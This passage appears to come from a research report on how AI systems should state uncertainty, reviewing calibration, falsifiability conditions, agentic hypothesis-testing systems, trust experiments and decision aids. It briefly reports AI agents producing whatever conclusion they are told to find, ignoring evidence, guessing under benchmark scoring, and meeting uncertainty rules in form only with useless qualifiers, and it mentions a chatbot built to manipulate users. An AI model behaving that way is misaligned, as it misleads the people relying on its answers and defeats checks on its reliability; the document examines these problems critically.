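Probabilities are also hard to falsify, because a single outcome can't show that a figure such as 43% was wrong. Popper conceded that no finite run of observations strictly contradicts a probability. Scientists reject probabilities anyway by deciding to treat very improbable results as ruled out.

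That decision needs a set of claims. Suppose a system gives 70% to each of 50 independent claims, and 26 come true. That is 52%, when the system led its users to expect 35 true claims. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves such a percentage, is:

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065

The result is therefore (0.70 − 0.52) / 0.065 = 2.8 standard errors below the stated rate. A system whose 70% claims came true 70% of the time would do this badly in about one of every 180 sets of 50 claims. The result discredits the stated rate for the set as a whole, but each of the 24 false claims is compatible with 70% on its own, and the total doesn't show which claims deserved a lower figure.

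The calculation assumes that the claims are independent. If the 50 claims were really 25 pairs, with both claims in each pair true or both false, the standard error would be 9.2 points and the same result would be only 2.0 standard errors low. Detecting smaller faults also takes more claims. If the true rate were 60%, it would take 84 claims for the expected gap of 10 points to equal two standard errors.

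A reader can use a falsifiability condition to correct the current answer, but needs a record of many answers to show that the AI's stated percentages are unreliable.

### The parts of a usable condition

"This assessment could change if the logs show anything unusual" sounds like a falsifiability condition, but it gives the engineer almost nothing to do. A usable version, again with invented figures, might read:

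> The website failed at 2:10. If the firewall's log shows that requests stayed below twice their usual number throughout the hour before, the probability of an attack falls from 43% to 10%. If requests reached twice their usual number in that hour, it rises to 93%. If the log has a gap in that hour, the probability stays at 43%. The network team should check the log by 3:00.

| Part | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
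|---|---|---|
| Observable event | Requests recorded at the firewall | Nobody knows what to look for |
| Threshold | Twice the usual number | People argue afterwards about what counts as "unusual" |
| Date | Check by 3:00 | The check can wait until the decision has passed |
| Source | The firewall's own log, without gaps | People pick whichever record suits them |
| Revision | 43% becomes 10% or 93% | People see the result and keep their opinion |

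The revisions come from Bayes' rule. Suppose that traffic stays quiet before 14% of attacks and before 95% of other outages like this one. The probability of an attack after a quiet hour is then:

(0.43 × 0.14) / (0.43 × 0.14 + 0.57 × 0.95) = 0.10

The same calculation with 0.86 and 0.05 gives a 93% probability of an attack after a busy hour. The 14% also deals with Duhem's problem, because it covers attacks the firewall would miss, such as one from inside the company. A quiet log therefore lowers the probability of an attack but doesn't rule one out.

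An auditor can check these revisions without knowing anything about firewalls. The system's figures imply a 60% chance of a quiet hour and a 40% chance of a busy one. Weighted by those chances, the revised probabilities must average to the starting figure, and they do, since 0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 93% is about 43%. If both results raised the probability of an attack, the figures would contradict each other. Auditors can't run this check on ODNI's indicators because analysts don't have to state the size or direction of the change.

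A condition can have all five parts and still be a poor choice. For example, a confession by the attacker would settle the matter but is unlikely to arrive by 3:00. The engineer needs an observation that is available in time and much more probable under one explanation than under its rivals.

### Software that runs its own tests

If a condition is precise enough, a program can check it. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, present a system called POPPER that uses language models to design and run tests of a hypothesis. One of their examples is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. POPPER starts from the *null hypothesis*, that the gene has no such effect, and tries to refute it:

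1. A model reads descriptions of the available datasets, but not the data, and proposes something that should hold if the null hypothesis is true. For instance, the gene's activity should not rise and fall with that of genes related to interleukin-2.
2. A relevance check discards the proposal if it doesn't really follow from the null hypothesis.
3. Another model writes and runs the analysis. It reports a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the proposal is true.
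4. The program converts the p-value into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, and multiplies it by the earlier ones.
5. If the product reaches 10, POPPER rejects the null hypothesis and counts the original hypothesis as validated. Otherwise it runs another test, up to a limit of three or five.

The conversion is e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The figures for ZAP70 fit κ = 0.5, which makes e equal to 0.5/√p. The first test had a p-value of 1 and an e-value of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088 and an e-value of 5.3, which brought the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth, with a p-value of 0.00047, took the published product to 30.8, well past 10. (That total implies that the third test counted as 0.5.)

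The limit of 10 corresponds to an error rate of 10%. If the null hypothesis is true, each e-value averages at most 1, like the return on a £1 bet in a game that doesn't favour the gambler. Someone who starts with £1 and stakes everything each time has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching £10. POPPER can therefore check the combined e-value after every test and stop at any point without exceeding that error rate. Someone who recalculated an ordinary p-value after each new result, and stopped at the first significant one, would be wrong more often than the stated rate.

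This guarantee requires that every test follows from the null hypothesis, that the models choose each test without seeing its data, and that the p-values are valid. Huang and colleagues checked how well the guarantee held in practice by shuffling data columns to create hypotheses they knew were false.

| Set of hypotheses | False ones accepted | True ones accepted | False ones accepted without the relevance check |
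|---|---|---|---|
| Six fields, including sociology and economics | 10.3% | 63.8% | 13.4% |
| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% | 34.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% | 30.0% |

The error rates were near or below the 10% target. Without the relevance check, they rose sharply on the gene questions because refuting an irrelevant statement then counted as support. The results above used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nine specialists given the same interleukin-2 task had similar error rates and took almost ten times as long, though the group was too small for a close comparison. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2, so the mathematics doesn't keep errors low when the model designs bad tests.

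POPPER tries to refute the opposite of the user's hypothesis, rather than the hypothesis itself. If it can't refute the opposite, the hypothesis is left unvalidated but not refuted, which happened to about four in ten of the true hypotheses. For the outage, such a system could report evidence of an attack, but the absence of a report wouldn't rule one out. The engineer's condition also has to be able to show that an attack wasn't the cause.

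Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, object that POPPER only reanalyses existing databases. They want every claim that an AI agent draws from existing data to come with the agent's best attempt to refute it, and they want agents to design new experiments as well. To show the danger, they told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in an American health survey and another to find none. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each extra 10 units of vitamin D. The second found a change of about +0.005 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to +0.06. That interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the experiment shows that an agent can produce the headline result it is asked for, which is a good reason to fix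 the threshold and source before the analysis.

Newer systems focus on how agents revise their beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) cites an analysis in which AI agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of recorded runs and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only about a quarter of cases. The paper's system gives each hypothesis a probability that can change only when the agent attaches evidence that passes a check. The agent may call a hypothesis "supported" at 0.8 or above and "refuted" at 0.2 or below. In research on crystal structures, one hypothesis fell from 0.50 to 0.14 and was refuted.

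An ordinary planning agent with the same model, GPT-5.5, spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The difference is partly due to the set-up, since only the other agent had a tool for recording beliefs, and it doesn't show that the other agent's conclusions were better. None of that agent's hypotheses that started above 0.7 were overturned. As Takahara and Mizoguchi point out, the agent may have been right about those, or may not have tested them hard enough. The same doubt applies to a system that writes falsifiability conditions for its own preferred answer.

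*EvoBelief* (October 2026) guards against counting evidence twice by treating all the readings from one experimental design as a single test, so a long experiment can't add support with every reading. Two monitoring tools that report the same slowdown would count once. The agents worked in text-based simulations, and the paper notes that noisier settings would need statistical tests instead of simple counts. According to *EvoSCM* (2026), such bookkeeping is new because earlier laboratory agents typically kept no explicit model that an experiment could correct.

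### No certificate, no verdict

*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, March 2026) argues that in high-stakes fields an AI system should assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that outsiders can inspect and contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined" and give a reason. The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert a mathematical statement, or its negation, without a proof.

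A certificate contains the claim, the evidence and calculation behind it, the assumptions, the scope, the date and the origin of the sources. The system computes a lower and an upper bound on the support for the claim and compares them with a public threshold. In Jülich's invented example, citizens ask whether a minister took bribes, and the threshold is 0.7. Early press reports give bounds of 0.42 and 0.81, so the answer is "Undetermined". A congressional report then raises the bounds to 0.76 and 0.84, and the system may assert the claim. If the evidence had cleared the minister, with bounds of 0.12 and 0.29, the answer would have been "Denied".

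When the answer is undetermined, the system can also list evidence that might change it, such as audited contracts or sworn testimony. This resembles a falsifiability condition, although the example doesn't show how far each item would move the bounds.

The rule for "Denied" has a serious flaw. The label applies whenever the upper bound is below 0.7, so a claim with support between 0.55 and 0.65 gets the same label as one with almost none. Suppose the bounds in the outage lie 10 points either side of 43%, 36% and 21%. If asked about each cause in turn, the system would deny the attack, the configuration error and the hardware fault, although its own figures imply that one of them must have happened.

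A citizen who reads "Denied" will probably think the minister is innocent, even if, as Jülich could reply, the labels describe what the system is entitled to say and not what is true. A second threshold would fix this. If denial required an upper bound below 0.3, for example, all three causes would be undetermined. The paper's separate rule for choosing among several answers also avoids the problem, because it picks an answer only if that answer's lower bound exceeds the upper bound of every other answer.

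The main formal argument is that a system must be able to answer "Undetermined". If a system always answers yes or no, and a sound certificate backs every answer, then it can decide every question in its scope. Most real systems can't, so they need a third answer. The proof is valid but short, and Jülich calls it "intentionally elementary". It assumes that a verdict needs a certificate, which a critic would dispute. It also doesn't show that "Undetermined" is better than "43% likely", since a probability isn't a verdict.

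The argument against probabilities is instead that fluent, confident answers discourage public debate even when they are calibrated. The paper doesn't test this claim about how people behave. An engineer who has to act before morning would lose useful information if "Undetermined" replaced the ranking of causes.

A certified claim can still be false, because the bounds may be correct for a score that measures the wrong thing, such as how closely news articles match the question. Jülich accepts this and also expects frequent abstention, which might frustrate users and drive them to less careful chatbots.

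### Do people use the conditions they get?

A falsifiability condition prompts readers to imagine that the answer is wrong. Psychologists have tested such prompts for decades, mostly by asking people to think of reasons against an answer themselves. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people choose answers to general-knowledge questions and then write down a reason for or against their choice. Writing a reason against it brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, while writing a reason for it did not.

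*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two instructions given to people with firm views on the death penalty before they read studies of whether it deters murder. Some were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite. The second instruction reduced bias more. This favours a specific falsifiability condition over a general reminder that AI can make mistakes.

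One or two good falsifiability conditions may be more useful than a long list. *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, reports that when people had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently, they became more convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable. Finding ten was hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched. But when a chatbot supplies the conditions, readers don't have to work them out themselves, so they may miss the benefit of doing so.

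Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning indicators, such as troop movements, for a similar purpose. Before the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence saw Egyptian forces massing near the Suez Canal but explained the build-up as an exercise. This let analysts keep their assumption that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, blamed stubborn attachment to that assumption. Agreeing in advance what level of build-up would require a revision, and what the revision would be, might have made the evidence harder to explain away, though we can't tell from one failure whether it would have worked.

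The experiments on AI answers in earlier sections tested percentages, hedges, diagrams and lists. None gave people an observation that would show the answer was wrong, so they don't establish whether an engineer would open the firewall log. The closest evidence is mixed. Most people in the fact-checking experiment read source documents that appeared right beside the claim, which suggests putting the log next to the condition. But the people who saw Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram of arguments for and against an answer did less checking of their own. A reader could similarly take a well-written condition as a sign that somebody has already checked it.

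## What do the requirements cost, and how can they be met in form only?

Qualifiers take time to read. In the outage example, the bare answer has 5 words and the qualified one has 54, which adds about 12 seconds at an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute. That hardly matters when a website is down, but someone who asks a chatbot 50 questions a day would spend about ten extra minutes reading, often about trivial things. Checking an answer takes even longer, and changes nothing if the answer was already right.

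A qualifier can also put people off good advice. In the worked example, a hedge on every answer led to six fewer correct decisions in a hundred. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports trials in which people who learned how uncertain the evidence was were less likely to say they would wear glasses to protect themselves from COVID-19. That is a reasonable response to weak evidence, and it does harm only if the glasses work.

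### Less confidence in the same decisions

Hospital wards usually plan nurses' shifts four to ten weeks ahead, before anyone knows how much care patients will need or how many staff will be ill. In an October study, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues tested a prototype that forecasts both (*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 2026). The 16 participants, all staff at one hospital, were 12 ward managers or their assistants and four registered nurses.

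Everyone used three versions. The first showed each forecast as a line, the second added a shaded 95% prediction interval and a note on how to read it, and the third also showed how past forecasts had turned out. The scores in the table range from 0 to 1 and reflect both the days people missed and the days they named wrongly.

| | Line only | With interval | With interval and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
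| Confidence in own decisions (1–7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| Finding the days that needed action (0–1) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Finding the days with the least uncertain care demand (0–1) | n/a | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Finding the days with the most uncertain absences (0–1) | n/a | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Adding the interval lowered people's confidence in their decisions by about a point, but they found the days that needed action about equally well with or without it. Many also misread the interval. When the researchers asked which day was most uncertain, people often chose the day when the shaded band was highest, not the day when it was widest. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" An experienced planner said the warning was not much use, but also said that very uncertain absences would be a reason to schedule spare staff.

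The sample is small, and the researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks. Every version of the screen also highlighted the days that needed action, so the interval could hardly improve the scores. Its main benefit might be having spare staff on the right days, which the study didn't measure. Lower confidence may be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain. Still, the percentage and the diagram that Villavicencio and colleagues tested also lowered confidence without improving the answers.

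### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Official statistics usually lose little trust when their uncertainty is given as a number. This matters to developers, who might worry that a system that admits doubt will look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people, who read short texts on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some texts gave only an estimate, while others added a range or a vague statement that the figure could be higher or lower. The table gives the pooled effects in standard deviations, compared with the estimate alone.

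| | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Vague statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range has no detectable effect on trust in the source. The researchers also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Giving the rate as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" did not reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

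Later studies had mostly similar results. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had null results, and found no overall effect on trust in the source.

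People can react in opposite ways even when the average effect is zero. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research in which between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. It is less clear who reacts badly. In the migration experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, attitudes to immigration did not affect how people responded to uncertainty. But Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, argue that admitting uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence supports what the reader already believes.

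Competing hypotheses may be more likely than ranges to reduce trust, because they can look like disagreement. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting a lack of consensus had a small negative effect (−0.12). *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reviews research in which conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer reduced trust in scientists. In the experiment by Lee, Son and colleagues, contradictory passages similarly made the AI seem less capable.

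Almost all of this evidence concerns governments, scientists and journalists, and people may judge a chatbot differently. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable. They considered high confidence in a wrong answer a serious failure, and one interviewee said it would probably make them stop using AI. This suggests that developers who want to keep users have some reason to make their chatbots express uncertainty. However, a chatbot would express uncertainty many times a day, and Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether such repetition affects trust.

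### Why models tend towards confident answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper traces such errors first to the data. A model can't work out a rarely mentioned birthday from other birthdays, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a newly trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

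Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a test has 100 questions and gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model reliably answers 60 correctly, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right.

| Scoring | Guesses on all 40 | Says "I don't know" on all 40 |
|---|---|---|
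| Nothing off for a wrong answer | 70 | 60 |
| Three points off for a wrong answer | −20 | 60 |

Under the first rule, guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance, and it is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues would instead state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its average score is:

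p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 (the paper misprints it as 2), and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and under the grading instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

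This explains why models guess, but not fully why they leave out the uncertainty. An accuracy test would give "an attack, 43% likely" the same score as "an attack", so it gives developers no reason to include or remove the percentage.

People's preferences add a more direct pressure towards confident answers. Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, and *Relying on the Unreliable* found that the people making these choices were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Developers often use the choices to build a *reward model*, a program that scores answers during training. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and co-workers found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whether or not the answers were good. Training on preferences can make calibration much worse. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4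 (2023) gives a calibration error of 0.007 on a set of exam questions before this training and 0.074 after it.

OpenAI has since trained some models to decline more often. Its 2025 article accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% of the time and declined 1% of the questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% of the time and declined 52%. The older model ranks first on accuracy, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

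Researchers have also changed the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and co-workers, 2025) gives a model one point for a right answer and then subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence, as in the Brier score. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states confidence p, the average reward is q² − (p − q)², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. These changes have not solved the problem everywhere, since GPT-6 Sol never chose "None of the above" in the medical test.

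### Qualifiers that tell the reader nothing

If a rule requires only that qualifiers be present, a developer can satisfy it with useless ones. For the outage, the system could write:

> An attack caused the outage, although a meteorite strike is also possible. Repair will take between one minute and one year (90% interval). This assessment will change if the attacker's own records prove there was no attack. AI can make mistakes.

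That answer has an uncertainty bound, a competing hypothesis, a falsifiability condition and a general warning, but the engineer learns no more from it than from "An attack caused the outage."

The interval from one minute to one year will almost never miss the true value, so it would pass any test that requires at least 90% coverage. Requiring exactly 90% wouldn't help much, because a system could meet that target by giving the same interval for nine questions in ten and a range that is certain to be wrong for the tenth.

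The meteorite is an alternative nobody believes. Including it can make the main answer look stronger, because readers see a rival explanation considered and dismissed as absurd. Under a rule like Directive 203, which doesn't require a probability for each alternative, a system can comply by listing the meteorite and omitting the configuration error, which was nearly as likely as the attack. Requiring a probability would show that the meteorite is very unlikely, but it wouldn't reveal that the configuration error is missing.

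An AI can meet the falsifiability requirement in form only by naming an observation that nobody can make. For example, it might say that the attacker's records could refute its answer about a suspected attack, but nobody will get those records, and if there was no attacker, they don't exist. A condition can also be easy to check but almost certain not to occur, such as the presence of a log entry that would be missing whatever the cause.

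A warning that appears on every answer can't help anyone decide which answers to check, and people get used to it. Companies still have a reason to use one if they can be penalized for leaving out a warning but not for adding an unnecessary one. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law, requires businesses to warn people about exposure to listed chemicals. Many businesses post warnings without testing whether the exposure is high enough to require one, because posting one is cheaper than risking a lawsuit.

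Qualifiers can also be useless when nobody intends to evade a rule. In two of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, putting "estimated" or "around" before a number did not make readers see it as more uncertain. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models' phrases for certainty did not match the underlying numbers, and that the mismatch varied with the subject. A chatbot could therefore write "somewhat uncertain" after every forecast in good faith, comply with a rule that asked for a phrase, and still mislead people about which forecasts to rely on.

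### A score that penalises useless intervals

For numerical ranges, statisticians have a measure that penalises both excessive width and misses. The *interval score* of a 90% interval from L to U, when the true value turns out to be x, is:

interval score = (U − L) + 20 × (distance by which x falls outside the interval)

The distance is zero if x is inside, and a lower score is better. The factor of 20 comes from 2 divided by the 10% of cases that the interval may miss. Suppose that three systems forecast a repair that ends up taking 30 hours:

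| 90% interval (hours) | Width | Penalty for missing | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 50 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 25 to 35 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 25 to 28 | 3 | 20 × 2 = 40 | 43 |

The first two intervals both contain the true value, so they would do equally well on a coverage test, but the narrower one has a much better score. The third is the narrowest but scores worst of the three because it misses the true value by two hours. An interval from one minute to one year would score about 8,760.

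The factor of 20 also means that an honest interval gets the best expected score. Raising the upper end by one hour always adds 1 to the score, but it removes about 20 in penalties whenever the repair takes longer than that. The extra hour therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of a longer repair is more than one in 20, or 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best interval leaves a 5% chance on each side, which makes it a true 90% interval.

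In the earlier example of 100 past repairs, the prediction interval of 2.7 to 9.3 hours would score about 8.3 on average, and the confidence interval of 5.7 to 6.3 hours would score about 26. The measure therefore penalizes developers who supply the wrong kind of interval as well as those who supply a useless one.

One result is weak evidence of an interval's quality, because even a good interval sometimes misses and a bad one can look precise. Scores also depend on the units and on how predictable the cases are, so they can be compared fairly only between systems that forecast the same cases. Developers have a commercial reason to prefer intervals that are too narrow. Gretton and Mastroianni cite research in which people relied more on others' estimates when these came as narrow ranges than as wide ones. A user who sees only a narrow range can't tell whether its narrowness is justified.

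### Who takes the blame?

Critics can object that qualifiers protect the developer by shifting blame to the user. If the engineer calls the security team and the cause was a configuration error, the company that sells the system can argue that the engineer was warned of a 57% chance that it wasn't an attack and made the decision anyway. Directive 505 places responsibility on intelligence staff in the same way. A sentence that takes a developer no effort to add could then leave the blame for an error with someone who had no part in building the system and perhaps no time to check it.

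There is some evidence that stating uncertainty reduces blame. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, cite a study in which people learned of a terrorist attack and then saw earlier forecasts. The participants found forecasters who had stated uncertainty more credible and less worthy of blame. Reduced blame is fair to a forecaster whose uncertainty was well founded, but a developer could seek the same protection by putting a warning on every answer.

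Courts don't have to accept the excuse that the user should have checked the answer. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rules, but the tribunal said the customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The chatbot hadn't stated a probability, so the case doesn't settle whether a qualifier would have changed the outcome.

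The main reply to the objection is that leaving out the uncertainty misleads people more, because they don't read its absence as neutral. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* reports that people responded to unlabelled information much as they did to information labelled as based on high-quality evidence. They trusted and used information less when it was labelled as based on evidence of low or uncertain quality. Rathi and colleagues similarly found that people rely heavily on answers with no expression of confidence.

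Batteux and colleagues tested how people react when they learn that a claim was too certain. In November 2020, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. One group was told that the vaccine was 60% effective and would make it possible to lift restrictions. The other was told that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that the government hoped restrictions could end. Both groups trusted the speaker equally. They then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those given the confident version. Willingness to have the vaccine followed the same pattern.

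The stated range was also wrong, since 40% lies outside it, but the uncertain announcement still gave some protection. The experiment can't show how much of that protection came from the range, because the announcements also differed in what they promised. The announcements also came from a hypothetical official rather than a chatbot.

The reply is a good reason to state uncertainty, but it doesn't answer the complaint about blame. A developer can be required to disclose that an answer may be wrong and still be responsible if the disclosure is inaccurate. If a system gives a figure of 90%, users and regulators can count how often such answers are right and hold the company to that figure. They can't check a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" in this way, so it protects the developer more than a figure would while telling users less.

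## How can a requirement be designed and tested so that it changes decisions?

A requirement can govern the steps between an AI system's answer and a decision, as well as what the system displays. A company could have an engineer write down a suspected cause before seeing the system's, or check a log before acting on a doubtful answer. The system could also withhold answers below a set probability, or show how often it has been right. Each measure takes time or effort, and some are much better supported by evidence than others.

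### Thinking before seeing the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three ways of slowing people down, called *cognitive forcing functions*. Online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI system suggested answers and was right 75% of the time. In one design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. Comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these groups also saw a confidence percentage when the system was uncertain.

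When the AI system picked the wrong ingredient, people in the comparison groups followed it 64% of the time, and people using the slower designs followed it 48% of the time. In these cases, 8% of the comparison groups' choices were right, compared with 27% with the slower designs and 49% among people without any AI. Over all the meals, accuracy was almost the same, at 56% in the comparison groups and 57% with the slower designs. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on the rest was about 72% in the comparison groups and 67% with the slower designs. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that such designs reduced reliance on right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

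People rated the slower designs as more complex but not more difficult. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to impose a 30-second wait when a click might work as well. The benefit when suggestions were wrong was clear only among people who enjoy demanding thinking, who were already doing better than the rest.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters when people see an AI's assessment. They had 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants. The AI assessment agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. People judged the third defendant more accurately if they gave their verdict before seeing the assessment. This result is partly built into the design, because an assessment can't sway someone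 who hasn't seen it. The experiment also can't show what people lose by resisting good advice, because the assessment in the third case was always wrong.

Writing down a judgment before seeing the AI's answer doesn't stop that answer from influencing the final judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. For a given first estimate, an AI figure 10 points higher raised the final estimate by about 4.4 points. The advice influenced experts whether it would improve or worsen their estimates, and its influence was stronger under time pressure.

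The best trial with professionals found no overall advantage in having them answer before seeing the AI's analysis. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who wrote their own assessment first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors' own assessments had scored 75% before they saw any AI output. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding six doctors who departed from the instructions.

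The AI system alone scored 87%, so this trial mainly tested how doctors use good advice. The software received the doctor's answer together with the case, and the transcripts suggested that its supposedly independent analysis relied on that answer. If a rule requires two independent opinions, the software should produce its own before it receives the user's.

A simpler option is to change only the order in which people read the AI output and the evidence. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people more when they came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. But reading evidence first may not teach people to judge claims without AI. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 Americans practised judging health claims, some seeing evidence before the AI answer and others seeing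 the answer first. When they judged new claims without AI about eight days later, the evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and the estimated difference slightly favoured the answer-first group.

### Compulsory questions

A rule could make people answer a question about the AI output instead of pausing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Some participants first identified the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither.

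People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer of the faulty drafts than people who considered "what if" changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. Doing both didn't help. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful. When the researchers adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, the odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half as high for the group that looked for assumptions as for the group that got no questions. Because the result reverses with the method of analysis, it is a poor basis for a rule.

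Asking users to do less may work better. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot designed to manipulate their choices. Those who saw no warning followed its steering 71.7% of the time. A short warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers detected no improvement over no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. All the steering was manipulative, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning would also make people less likely to follow good advice.

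### Withholding doubtful answers

A threshold rule stops the system from recommending an answer whose probability is below a set level. In the medical test of GPT-6 Sol, when the right diagnosis was on the list, a 90% threshold would have held back all 12 of the model's wrong diagnoses, but also 17 of its 40 right ones. The doctor would then have had to find those 17 alone.

People also respond to the absence of advice itself. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this in October with 455 people who made eight financial decisions. One group got AI advice every time. The other group was told that the system would advise only when its input was likely to help, and then saw "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people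 switched to the recommended option.

| | Always advised | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as financially skilled | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding advice made the self-rated experts more willing to take it later, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own views. The fall in other people's willingness was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two groups' responses was. A threshold might therefore suit specialists better than the public.

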